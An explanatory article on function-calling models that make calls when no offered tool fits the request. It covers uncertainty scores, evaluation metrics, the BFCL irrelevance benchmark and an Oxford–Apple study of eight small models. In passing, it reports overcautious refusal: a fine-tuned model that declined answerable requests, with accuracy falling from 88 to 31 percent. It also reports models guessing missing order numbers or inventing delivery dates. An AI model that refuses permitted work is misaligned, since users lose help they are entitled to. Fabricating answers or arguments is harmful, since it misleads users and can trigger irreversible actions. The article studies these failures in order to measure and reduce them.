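# Uncertainty in function calling when no available tool fits the request

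## Function calling, requests no tool can serve, and how uncertainty is scored

Function calling lets a language model use outside software. A developer describes functions to the model, such as one that looks up the weather or one that cancels an order. The model may then answer a user's request with a structured call to one of these functions, which a program runs. Developers also call this tool calling or tool use, and refer to the functions as tools.

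When none of the available functions can do what a user asks, the model should make no call, but models often make one anyway. One proposed safeguard is to compute an uncertainty score from the model's output, which rises when the output is likely to be wrong, and to stop the call when the score is high. Whether this works when no function fits the request depends on what such scores measure.

### How a call comes about

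OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of functions. The model responds with a function call. The application runs the code for that function, then sends the result back to the model. The model then writes a reply for the user or makes further calls. Each function on the list has a name, a plain-language description of when and how to use it, and a schema that formally defines its parameters, the inputs it takes. For example, a weather function might have a city as its only parameter. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model returns the function's name with "Paris" as the argument, the application fetches the temperature, and the model puts it in a sentence.

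The model "emits a structured request", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out. This request, or call, is text that the model produces token by token (a token is a word or part of one), just as it produces prose. Researchers can therefore apply to calls the uncertainty scores that they first designed for written answers.

By default, the model may make no call, one call or several. Developers can change this with a setting that OpenAI calls `tool_choice`. The value `none` prevents calls, and `required` forces at least one, so under `required` the model cannot respond correctly when no function fits the request. Another setting, strict mode, guarantees that a call follows the function's schema, but not that the function suits the request.

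A reader may doubt a wrong sentence or look it up, but a wrong function call goes to a program, which executes it. The most worrying calls are well formed and have consequences. A garbled call is fairly safe because software that cannot parse it will not run it. Many well-formed calls are also harmless, such as fetching the weather for the wrong city, which wastes only a moment. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., 2026) gives transferring money and deleting data as examples of calls whose effects cannot be reversed.

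### Four ways to make a wrong call

Suppose a shop's customer assistant runs on a language model that can call only one function, `cancel_order`, with one required parameter, the order number `id`. A customer asks, "When will order 4182 arrive?" The function cannot look up a delivery date. If the model answers with `cancel_order(id=4182)`, the call is well formed but inappropriate in the sense used by *T-Lens* (2026), a paper on stopping bad tool calls, because no offered tool serves the request. A request paired only with functions that cannot satisfy it is an irrelevance case. Ye and colleagues reproduce a benchmark item of this kind, which pairs a request for the area of a triangle with a single function that computes body mass index.

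Now suppose the customer writes "Cancel my order" and gives no number. The function fits, but a required parameter is missing, so the model should ask for it. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Opus models tend to ask, while Sonnet models may instead fill in a plausible value. A guessed order number could do real damage. Asking the customer for the number would solve the problem, but no further information from the customer would make `cancel_order` report a delivery date.

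Another customer asks what "dispatched" means, and the shop has since added a function that searches its help pages. The model could explain the word without any tool, so a search would be more unnecessary than wrong. The developer partly controls when the model calls a tool, because an instruction in the system prompt (the standing text that precedes the conversation) can make a call more or less likely.

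Finally, suppose a customer writes "Cancel order 4182" and the model swaps two digits, producing `cancel_order(id=4128)`. The request is answerable and needs a call, but the order number in the call is wrong. Wrong arguments, a wrong choice among several functions and a wrong number of calls are all ordinary errors.

What follows covers the irrelevance case and compares it mainly with ordinary errors. A reader cannot tell the two apart from the call alone, because the difference depends on which functions are available. If the shop adds a `track_order` function, the question about arrival becomes answerable, and the same `cancel_order(id=4182)` changes from an inappropriate call into an ordinary error.

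Making no call doesn't guarantee a good answer either. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) sorts a model's possible responses into four types: calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, saying it is unable to answer, and answering directly. Every question in the paper's test set needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. For example, the shop's model might cancel nothing and tell the customer, with no basis, that the parcel will arrive on Thursday.

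### Declining and withholding

A system can avoid running an inappropriate call in two ways. The model can decline, meaning it makes no call, or it can propose a call that a separate check stops before it runs. *T-Lens* calls the second case withholding. "Abstention" covers both.

Researchers can score the uncertainty of a function call only if the model makes one, and as Ye and colleagues point out, a correct refusal contains no call. When no tool fits the request, they can therefore test these scores only on the inappropriate calls a model makes. A model that declines reliably makes few such calls, and those few may be unusually hard to detect. Good test results also don't show how often the model declines.

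Either mechanism can also prevent necessary calls. The model may decline too readily, or a strict check may block calls that the model got right. A withheld call at least stays on record, so a system can pass it to a person for approval. Withholding is the only protection available under the `required` setting.

### Scores from a single answer

The simplest uncertainty scores use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens as it writes. Let x stand for the request together with the list of functions. The answer consists of n tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given x and all the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these:

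p(y | x) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Multiplying many token probabilities quickly gives a very small number, so researchers usually work with the negative natural logarithm, −ln pᵢ, which is 0 for a certain token and grows as the probability falls. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the most probable token at every step. Suppose it produces the shop's inappropriate call this way, with the following made-up probabilities.

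| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| `cancel_order` | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| `id` | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| `=` | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| `4182` | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| `)` | 0.99 | 0.010 |

The remaining 0.20 of the probability at the first token is mostly on words that would begin a plain-text refusal. The remaining 0.10 at the equals sign is on the same sign with spaces around it, which doesn't change what the program does.

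Ye and colleagues compare three ways of condensing such a column into one number:

MAX = the largest −ln pᵢ = 0.22

AVG = (1/n) · Σ −ln pᵢ = 0.063

G-NLL = Σ −ln pᵢ = 0.38

G-NLL stands for greedy negative log-likelihood. Its value of 0.38 corresponds to a probability of about 0.68 for the whole call. MAX depends only on the least probable token. Adding six near-certain tokens would halve AVG, even though the model would be just as uncertain about cancelling. G-NLL avoids this problem but tends to grow with length, so a long correct call can score worse than a short wrong one. As a control, Ye and colleagues also use the number of tokens, here 6, as a score. If token count did well, length might explain why the other scores do too.

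The name G-NLL comes from *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024), which derives the measure from the theory of scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts against what actually happens. The penalty here is 0 if the outcome is the answer that the forecast makes most likely, and 1 otherwise. When outcomes follow the model's own distribution, the expected penalty is 1 − p(most likely answer | x), which ranks answers in the same order as −ln p(most likely answer | x). The derivation does not involve dividing by length.

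No one can search every possible answer for the most likely one, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer instead, which may not be the most likely. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, while the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36.

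In the shop example, more than a quarter of the G-NLL comes from the spacing around an equals sign. Ye and colleagues therefore define a variant that sums only over "semantically meaningful" tokens, which determine whether to call a function, which function to call, which parameters and values to use, and how many of each. The variant leaves out tokens that the syntax dictates. Without the equals sign, the example's score falls to 0.27.

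### Scores from repeated answers

For a second family of scores, the model answers the same request several times. Each time, the system draws every token at random in proportion to its probability, so the answers can differ. Suppose ten answers to the shop's customer consist of seven that read `cancel_order(id=4182)`, one with the same call but spaces around the equals sign, and two with an identical sentence saying that no tool can look up deliveries. These frequencies are close to what we would expect from the table.

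Predictive entropy is the average of −ln p(y | x) over everything the model might write:

PE = −Σ p(y | x) · ln p(y | x), summed over all possible answers y

The sum has too many terms to compute, so the usual estimate is the average of −ln p(y | x) over the samples. If the spaced call has probability 0.076 and the refusal 0.15, the ten samples give (7 × 0.38 + 2.58 + 2 × 1.90) / 10, or about 0.90. Aichberger and colleagues use this form. Ye and colleagues first divide each sample's total by its own length, to put the result on a per-token scale. With six tokens in each call and eight in the refusal, the average is then about 0.13. The two groups use the same name for different quantities, so their values are not comparable.

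Predictive entropy counts the spaced and unspaced calls as two different answers. Semantic entropy is meant to remove that kind of false disagreement. In the form that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give it, the method first sorts the samples into groups that share a meaning and then computes the entropy over groups:

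SE = −Σ p(c | x) · ln p(c | x), summed over groups c

For ordinary sentences, Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together when each logically implies the other. Function calls allow stricter tests, and Ye and colleagues use two. The first, exact text matching, groups answers only if they are identical character for character. The ten samples then fall into groups of seven, one and two, and the entropy is 0.80. The second parses each call into its function name and arguments, a structure known as an abstract syntax tree, and ignores spacing and the order of named arguments. This produces groups of eight and two, and the entropy drops to 0.50. The remaining entropy reflects only the disagreement that matters, between cancelling the order and declining to call.

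Both figures use the discrete version of semantic entropy, which takes a group's share of the samples as its probability and so works even when a provider does not reveal token probabilities. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. For the parsed groups above, it gives only 0.22 when every repeated sample is counted, because a likely answer is then weighted twice, by how often it appears and by its own probability. Self-consistency, an even simpler measure, is the share of the largest group (0.8 here), so a higher value means less uncertainty.

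Now suppose all ten samples are `cancel_order(id=4182)`. There is one group with a share of 1, so semantic entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0, its lowest possible value, even though every call would cancel an order that the customer wants. The formula measures only how much the samples disagree, not whether the call is sensible. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly limit their method to confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with incidental details such as the random seed, and set aside answers that are consistently wrong. Irrelevance cases seem prone to consistent mistakes, since there may be only one function to call and the model can copy the order number from the request.

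G-NLL would still be 0.38 for that call, and so would undivided predictive entropy, because it averages ten equal values. But both would also be close to zero if the model had given each of the six tokens a probability of 0.999.

The zero also describes only those ten samples, not the model's full distribution. A refusal with a 5 percent chance of appearing will be absent from ten draws about 60 percent of the time. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) treat this as a general bias of the discrete version. Small samples miss rare groups, so the estimated entropy is too low on average. More samples reduce the bias, but each one requires another run of the model.

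### Asking the model: P(True)

P(True) dispenses with the hesitation in the text and puts a question to the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question with a proposed answer, which the model itself wrote earlier, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability that the model gives to the first option:

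P(True) = p(A | question, proposed answer)

In one version, the prompt also lists several of the model's other attempts as "brainstormed ideas". Ye and colleagues apply this version to function calling. In their prompt, one incorrect and one correct example about dividing 19 by 53 come before the request, the functions, ten sampled answers and the proposed call. The prompt also includes an instruction to state in the answer if none of the functions can be used. A high P(True) means confidence, so the uncertainty score is 1 − P(True). If the model assigned a probability of 0.7 to "true" for the shop's call, its uncertainty would be 0.3.

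Of these scores, only P(True) involves asking whether the call suits the request. The others measure how unsure the model is, but not why. A probability of 0.80 on `cancel_order` could mean that the model leaned partly towards refusing, or that the request was answerable and two functions both looked plausible. The score would be the same in either case. *T-Lens* treats applicability (whether an offered tool can serve the request) as a separate signal from uncertainty. A model can be sure of a call to a tool that does not apply, and it can also be unsure which arguments to use when a tool does apply.

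### How to judge a score

Selective prediction means using a score, here an uncertainty score, to decide which outputs to act on. The system picks a threshold, executes the calls that score below it and withholds the rest. For example, suppose the system proposes five calls. Three are good, with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and two are bad, with scores of 0.30 and 0.60.

The most common measure, AUROC, is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but it has a simpler reading as a ranking probability:

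AUROC = P(bad call scores higher than good call) + ½ · P(the two tie)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked bad call has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly picked good one. The five calls form six pairs of one bad call and one good call. The bad call at 0.60 scores higher than all three good calls, and the bad call at 0.30 scores higher than two of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Ties are common with semantic entropy because a call that the model repeats ten times scores zero whether it is good or bad.

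Ye and colleagues stress that AUROC does not average over tasks the way accuracy does. Suppose one task has a good call with an uncertainty score of 0.1 and a bad one with 0.2, and another task has a good call with 0.5 and a bad one with 0.6. Each task alone has an AUROC of 1.0, but when the tasks are pooled, only three of the four pairs of good and bad calls are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A system in use normally applies one threshold to every request, so the pooled figure is the relevant one, and it depends on the mix of requests in the test. A test that includes both irrelevance cases and answerable requests can therefore give a different AUROC from a test with only answerable requests or a different mixture.

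AUROC also does not measure how much a user gains from withholding uncertain calls. A plot of the accuracy of executed calls against coverage, the share of calls executed, shows this. With all five calls executed, accuracy is 60 percent. Withholding the most uncertain call raises it to 75 percent. Also withholding the next, the good call at 0.40, lowers it to 67 percent, and executing only the two most certain calls raises it to 100 percent. Ye and colleagues summarise such curves with two measures. The first is the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, rescaled so that 0 is the best possible ordering and 1 is a random one. The second, the prediction-rejection ratio, is the reduction in errors achieved by using the score, as a fraction of the best achievable reduction, when the system withholds up to a set percentage of calls, often 30 or 50.

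A third way is to set the threshold so that the check blocks a chosen share of good calls, and then count the bad calls it stops. To avoid losing any good calls, the shop must set the threshold above 0.40, and the check then stops one of the two bad calls. If the shop accepts losing one good call in three, it can lower the threshold to just above 0.10, and the check stops both bad calls.

How well a check scores depends on which calls count as good. *T-Lens* holds fixed the share of necessary calls that the check blocks, whether or not their details are right, and separately reports how many fully correct calls the check blocks. Under the first measure, blocking a cancellation with two swapped digits counts against the check, even though the customer would want it blocked. This measure suits a check meant only to catch inappropriate calls, but it underrates one that also catches ordinary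 errors.

A confidence score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability. Of the calls with a calibrated score of 80 percent, 80 percent are right.

Calibration does not measure how well a score ranks right calls above wrong ones. If a model is right half the time and a score assigns 50 percent to every call, calibration is perfect, but AUROC is 0.5 and the score cannot help anyone choose which calls to stop. Squaring every confidence between 0 and 1 changes the calibration but preserves the order, and hence the AUROC. The probability that a model writes a particular call can also differ widely from the probability that the call is right. For the shop's call, the first is 0.68 and the second is zero, because no tool on the list could serve the request.

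## How benchmarks test whether a model declines when no function fits

Researchers need a set of irrelevance cases to measure how often a model makes inappropriate calls. They usually take these from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that no standard test existed before because it is hard to decide whether a call is valid and to collect varied functions from the real world. They check validity by comparing the structure of a call with a reference answer, so nobody has to run the function. For variety, they combine functions and requests from experts with others that users contributed.

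The benchmark launched in February 2024, according to the release notes in G-REPA's *bfcl_eval*, a copy of the project's code. Version 2 added the user-contributed requests, which Berkeley calls "live", in August 2024. Version 3 added multi-turn conversations a month later, and version 4 added agent tasks such as web search in July 2025. Version 4 is still the newest on Berkeley's own package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, where the latest package dates from March 2026.

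Most of the curated requests are answerable. Ye and colleagues, who build their test of uncertainty scores on BFCL, use four sets of answerable Python requests. In 400 "simple" requests, the model sees one function and must call it correctly. In 200 "multiple" requests, it must choose among several functions. In 200 "parallel" requests, it must call one function several times, and 200 "parallel-multiple" requests require both. Another 240 curated requests are irrelevance cases.

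### The triangle and the body mass index

BFCL's first irrelevance case asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only function on offer is `determine_body_mass_index`. The function requires a person's weight in kilograms and height in metres, according to the definition reproduced in EvalScope's *bfcl v4*. A model could copy the triangle's height into a call, but it would have to make up a weight, and the function would return a body mass index instead of an area. The next case asks for the solution of a quadratic equation and offers only a function that adds up a list of numbers.

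For an answerable request, BFCL's grading program compares the model's parsed call with a reference call. An irrelevance case has no reference call, so the program only checks whether the output contains a call. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, a model answers correctly if it explains why no function applies or simply responds without calling one.

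This rule is lenient. On the triangle item, a model earns full credit for replying "none of these functions can do that" or "25 square metres", the correct area. It also earns full credit for "50 square metres", because the program has no area to check the reply against. The made-up delivery date in the shop example would pass too, although When2Call would count it as an error. BFCL's irrelevance accuracy is therefore the share of cases in which the model makes no call, and a model can score high even if some of its replies are false.

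### Requests from users

The live part of BFCL has a much larger irrelevance set, but its size depends on the version. In the discussion post *How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, benchmark maintainer Huanzhi Mao lists 875 irrelevance cases and 41 "relevance" cases among 2,251 live requests. EvalScope, a separate toolkit for running benchmarks, lists 884 irrelevance cases and 16 relevance cases among the same number of requests for version 4, the current version.

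The most likely explanation is that the maintainers relabelled 25 of the relevance cases. Nine would have become irrelevance cases, and the other 16 ordinary "multiple" requests, each with a reference call. (Mao's post gives the number of "multiple" requests as 7, but it must have been 1,037 for the counts to add up to 2,251.) If this is right, the maintainers first thought that some function could serve those nine requests and later decided that none could. Whether a tool applies is sometimes a matter of judgement, even for the people who write the labels.

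The relevance set checks for the opposite fault, declining when a function does fit. *Specifying Test Categories*, an older file from the project, defines it only as user-contributed calls "with relevant function documentation". The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* adds that the model must make some call relevant to the request, but that the grader does not necessarily check the parameters. A cancellation call with two swapped digits could therefore pass as a relevance case, though it would fail as a "simple" one.

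The benchmark has only 16 cases, so it gives an imprecise estimate of how often a model declines when no function fits. Each case changes the score by more than 6 percentage points, and a model that gets 14 right has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 64 to 97 percent.

Older papers use the term "relevance detection" differently. In *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on the GLM family of models, it means recognising that the functions are unsuitable, which BFCL now calls "irrelevance detection".

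### Why a model that never calls anything gets a perfect score

A model that never makes a call gets every irrelevance case right, even if its output isn't a sensible refusal. Mao points out that some weak models score almost 100 percent on irrelevance because they ignore the formatting instructions, so the grader cannot decode their output and finds no call in it.

Under version 2, this distorted the overall live score, which was an average over all requests. Mao says about half of those requests were irrelevance cases, but by Mao's own counts the share was 39 percent. A model that produced only unreadable output would therefore have scored about 39 percent overall. Mao also notes that the maintainers chose the number of irrelevance cases. The share does not show how often real users ask for something no tool can do.

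A little algebra shows what the irrelevance score lacks. Let d be the share of irrelevance cases in which a model declines, and r the share of answerable requests on which it makes a call. Suppose that a model pays no attention to the functions and declines at random with probability q. Then d = q and r = 1 − q, so

d + r − 1 = 0

whatever q is. Such a model can have any irrelevance score from 0 to 100 percent. Statisticians call d + r − 1 Youden's index. It is 1 for a model that always declines when it should and never otherwise, and 0 for one that cannot tell the two situations apart.

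BFCL's main scores do not include r, but they do include a, the accuracy on answerable requests. Every correct answer to such a request contains a call, so r is at least as large as a, and

d + r − 1 ≥ d + a − 1

Readers can use this to quickly check any published pair of scores. If the right-hand side is well above zero, the model must be responding to which functions are available. If it is near zero, the scores aren't enough to tell whether the model is doing so, because a model may make many necessary calls with the wrong details.

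Training can raise one of the two scores and lower the other. *Hammer* (2024), a paper on small models for function calling, found that fine-tuning on a large set of function calls made models better at choosing a function but worse at noticing that none fits. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) reported the reverse problem in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, after fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of their own tasks and public examples of tool use. Some of the public examples contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". After training, the model's accuracy on BFCL's curated answerable requests fell from 88.0 to 31.4 percent.

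Their own test tasks did not reveal this damage, since the same model solved more than 99 percent of them. A test made up only of irrelevance cases would also have missed it, because a model that calls tools less often loses no points on such a test. Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 examples with stock refusals and limited how many of the remaining public examples opened without a call, and accuracy recovered to 84.8 percent.

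### How much declining counts in the overall score

Version 4 gives irrelevance a small, fixed weight. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* states the formula:

Overall = 0.4 · agentic + 0.3 · multi-turn + 0.1 · live + 0.1 · non-live + 0.1 · hallucination

"Non-live" here covers the curated answerable requests, and "hallucination" covers the curated and live irrelevance cases. The relevance set does not count at all.

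The same documentation shows the effect in a sample run of qwen-plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, on only ten cases per category. The model declined in all ten curated irrelevance cases and nine of the ten live ones, for a hallucination score of 95 percent. That score contributed 9.5 of its 52.1 overall points. If the model had declined in only 75 percent of the cases, its overall score would have been just 2 points lower.

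The fixed weight largely solves the problem Mao described, since a model that never calls a function now gets 10 points for its irrelevance cases instead of 39. But a model that makes an inappropriate call in every irrelevance case loses only those 10 points. Two models with the same overall score can therefore differ widely in how often they decline, and anyone choosing a model for the shop's assistant would have to check the irrelevance column.

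The multi-turn part of the score includes some conversations where a needed function is missing. In the sample run, qwen-plus succeeded in one of ten such conversations and five of ten ordinary ones. Ten cases are too few for a firm comparison, and the conversations with a missing function also test much besides declining. Still, a 95 percent score on single requests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in longer tasks.

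### What scores models get

In mid-2024, small models often failed to decline. *ChatGLM* lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, at 45.83 percent on what is now called irrelevance detection and 58.88 percent overall. The first score means that the model declined in 110 of 240 cases. Its accuracy on answerable requests, judged by the structure of the calls, was 59.25 percent. Together, the scores on irrelevance detection and answerable requests give a lower bound of only 0.05 on Youden's index, so they barely show that the model took any account of which functions it had.

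More recent small models do far better. In October 2026, Qwen3-4B scored 89.6 percent on irrelevance after training with Kovalenko and Redchych's best recipe for declining, with a BFCL average of 70.0. Before their training, the model declined about as often and had an average of 68.7. Together with its 88.0 percent on curated answerable requests, this puts the lower bound at roughly 0.78.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three models, each fine-tuned on a different synthetic dataset, and breaks down their errors by type. The figures below for the 200 parallel-multiple requests are sums across those types.

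| Training data | Inappropriate calls in 240 cases | Irrelevance accuracy | Parallel-multiple accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen | 6 | 97.5% | about 83% |
| ToolAce | 11 | 95.4% | about 55% |
| The paper's own dataset | 17 | 92.9% | about 80% |

The model trained on ToolAce data is second best at declining but by far the worst at the hardest answerable requests. It made the wrong number of calls in 36 percent of those requests, usually too few.

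In every inappropriate call, the name or parameters of the available tool overlapped with the request. For example, the model trained on the paper's own dataset called `lawsuit_search` when asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas. The triangle item has the same kind of overlap, because both the request and the function mention a height. Requests without such overlap may be easy to decline, and one objection to benchmarks that pair requests with tools at random is that they contain mostly easy cases.

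These figures come from small or specially fine-tuned models, apart from the twenty irrelevance cases in the qwen-plus run, so they do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 decline. A test of uncertainty scores may also include few inappropriate calls. The model trained on APIGen data made six in the whole curated set, and an AUROC based on six bad calls would be very imprecise.

### Removing a tool, or offering one that falls short

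ToolBeHonest, a 2024 benchmark, constructs irrelevance cases more deliberately. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, it either removes a tool that an answerable task needs or offers a tool that can't do everything the task requires. Suppose the shop's assistant has a `track_order` function, and a customer asks when a parcel to Norway will arrive. The first method would delete `track_order` from the list, and the second would replace it with a function that tracks only domestic parcels.

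Removal is easy to automate. *Hammer* created 7,500 training examples by deleting the correct functions from existing examples and changing the right answer to an empty list. The label can still be wrong if one of the remaining functions can fulfil the request. And if the remaining functions are unrelated to the request, the model may be able to decline without reading their descriptions closely.

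A tool that falls short makes for a harder case, but someone has to verify that it does fall short. Kovalenko and Redchych automate this step for their training data. They take a public request that a model had answered with a call and replace all its tools with one to three tools from other examples whose names and descriptions use similar vocabulary. They exclude tools that nearly duplicate the one the model had called. They then have the untrained Qwen3-4B answer each request and keep only the cases in which it declines, to drop those where a new tool might work.

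This filter is sensible for training data, but a benchmark could not use it to test the same model. The filter would remove every case in which that model makes an inappropriate call, so the model would score 100 percent on the rest.

Kovalenko and Redchych also compared the two kinds of case as training material. In one version, they removed the needed tool from about 10 percent of their own office tasks. The model learned to decline when a tool was missing from those tasks, but this did not carry over to BFCL's irrelevance cases. In another version, they replaced 1,500 of the public examples with requests whose tools were on the right topic but could not fulfill them. That raised BFCL irrelevance accuracy from 75.0 to 89.6 percent, but the model became less reliable at asking for confirmation before irreversible actions. A model may therefore decline reliably when a familiar tool is missing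 and still call `determine_body_mass_index` for a question about a triangle, so a good score on one kind of irrelevance case is weak evidence about the other.

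## The Oxford and Apple test of uncertainty scores on calls that should not be made

When a model fails to decline in an irrelevance case, a system can still withhold the call if a score marks it as uncertain. Ye and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Apple tested how well the standard scores do this, in what they believe is the first evaluation of uncertainty scores for function calling. They found that G-NLL, which needs only one answer from the model, separates bad calls from good ones about as well as scores that need ten. Its lead is largest when the test includes irrelevance cases. The figures below come from the paper's revised version of November 2026.

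### Eight models and their inappropriate calls

The researchers ran eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters: four Qwen models from Alibaba, three Gemma models from Google, and Ministral 8B from the French company Mistral. Each model gave one greedy answer to every request, which the researchers marked right or wrong by BFCL's rules. It then gave ten answers sampled at temperature 1, the setting at which each token is drawn from the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common.

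Sampling takes the most computing time. On one machine with four A100 graphics processors, generating the greedy answers for all eight models took about 40 minutes in total, and generating the ten samples took three hours.

Ye and colleagues left out greedy answers that a program could not parse, because such answers cannot do damage. This removed an average of 3.4 percent of the answers to the 1,000 answerable requests, but 17 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Counting the unparseable answers as errors instead barely changed the ranking of the scores.

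A correct refusal contains no call to score, so the researchers kept only the irrelevance cases in which the model made a call anyway. This left the following numbers of BFCL's 240 curated cases.

| Model | Inappropriate calls | Share of the 240 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 215 | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 121 | 50% |
| Ministral 8B | 102 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78 | 33% |
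| Gemma 2 9B | 61 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59 | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37 | 15% |

Each model's test set thus consists of its own mistaken calls. The smallest Qwen model calls a function almost regardless of the request, so its 215 calls must include some glaring mismatches. Qwen3 4B declined in 85 percent of the cases, so its set contains only the 37 calls it failed to rule out. The averages over eight models below give both sets equal weight.

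AUROC can't be computed on a set of only bad calls, since there are no good calls to rank them against. Ye and colleagues therefore mixed the inappropriate calls with answerable requests in two ways. The first mixture uses BFCL's 400 "simple" requests, which offer one function each, as the irrelevance cases do. The second uses all 1,000 answerable requests, some of which need several calls.

### AUROC with and without irrelevance cases

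The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight models. "Parsed" and "exact text" are the two ways of grouping sampled calls for semantic entropy.

| Score | Simple requests | Simple + irrelevance | All answerable | All + irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| AVG | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| MAX | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
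| Semantic entropy, exact text | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, parsed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Token count | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

G-NLL has the highest value in every column. When the inappropriate calls are included, G-NLL rises from 0.77 to 0.81 on simple requests and from 0.76 to 0.78 on all tasks combined. Semantic entropy with parsed grouping stays at 0.75 on simple requests.

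Small differences in the table mean little. The standard error for a single model averages about 0.045 on simple requests, because each model makes only a few dozen ordinary errors on them. Adding the inappropriate calls lowers it to about 0.025.

### Separating inappropriate calls from ordinary errors

The mixed figures do not show directly how well a score catches inappropriate calls, because the ordinary errors are still in the mixture. But the two can be pulled apart. AUROC compares bad calls with good calls, and irrelevance cases add bad calls without adding any good ones. Every inappropriate call therefore competes with the same good calls as every ordinary error. For any one model, the mixed AUROC is then a weighted average:

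AUROC(mixed) = [n₁ · AUROC(ordinary errors) + n₂ · AUROC(inappropriate calls)] / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of ordinary errors and n₂ the number of inappropriate calls. The second averages 95 per model. For the first, accuracy on the 400 simple requests is just under 92 percent, which makes about 33 errors. These numbers imply that 367 of 495 calls in the mixture are good, or 74 percent, close to the 75 percent accuracy that Ye and colleagues report. Putting in G-NLL's two published values gives

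0.81 = (33 · 0.77 + 95 · A) / 128, so A ≈ 0.82

where A is the AUROC on inappropriate calls alone. This is a rough estimate made from averages, and the paper does not report the quantity itself. The calculation treats eight quite different models as one average model, and rounding in the published figures could by itself move the answer between about 0.81 and 0.83.

If the estimate is near the truth, these models' inappropriate calls were no harder to detect than their ordinary errors, and perhaps a little easier. This is somewhat surprising, because a model can confidently copy a number from the request into the only function it has. An AUROC of 0.82 still means that when a good call is paired with an inappropriate one, the good call gets the higher uncertainty score nearly one time in five. *T-Lens* later measured an AUROC of only 0.685 for G-NLL, using other models and comparing inappropriate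 calls with all necessary calls, including faulty ones.

The same calculation gives about 0.75 for semantic entropy with parsed grouping, 0.81 for predictive entropy and 0.78 for P(True). P(True) does much better here than on ordinary errors, where it reaches 0.69, as one would expect from the only score that involves asking whether the call achieves the user's purpose. It still trails G-NLL, which doesn't involve asking the model a question.

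A higher P(True) also did not always mean that a call was more likely to be right. On the answerable requests, calls with a P(True) of around 0.2 were right about 75 percent of the time, but calls at around 0.5 were right only about 63 percent of the time. Accuracy then rose to about 90 percent at around 0.8 and fell again at higher scores. A developer cannot fix this by rescaling the score, because rescaling would leave the calls in the same wrong order.

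On the combined tasks, where the models make about 125 ordinary errors, the calculation gives G-NLL an AUROC of about 0.81 on inappropriate calls. AVG, which is G-NLL divided by length, scores about 0.85, even though its overall AUROC is lower. This advantage does not appear in the table.

Length is the likely reason. A correct answer to one of the harder requests may contain four calls, and G-NLL adds up the small amounts of uncertainty in all of them. An inappropriate call is usually a single short call, so it can have a lower total than a correct long answer. The token counts fit this explanation. Their AUROC falls from 0.61 to 0.49 when the inappropriate calls are included, so those calls must tend to be shorter than the correct ones. G-NLL does best overall because it ranks ordinary errors better. A developer who mainly wants to stop inappropriate calls, and whose users often need several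 calls at once, should probably try AVG as well.

### Why ten samples do not beat one answer

Ye and colleagues computed the difference in AUROC between G-NLL and semantic entropy for each model, then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences consistently favour one side. For simple requests with irrelevance cases, the median gap is 0.061 in favour of G-NLL (p = 0.008), and G-NLL scores higher in all eight models. For all requests with irrelevance cases, the median gap is 0.040 (p = 0.039). On the eight test sets without irrelevance cases, the median gap also favours G-NLL, but it ranges only from 0.006 to 0.033 and is never statistically significant.

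With eight models, 0.008 is the lowest p-value this test can produce. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper runs 30 such tests without correcting for their number, and half of the models belong to one family. There is good evidence that G-NLL beats semantic entropy on irrelevance cases for small models like these, but little evidence that it does so on the combined mixture.

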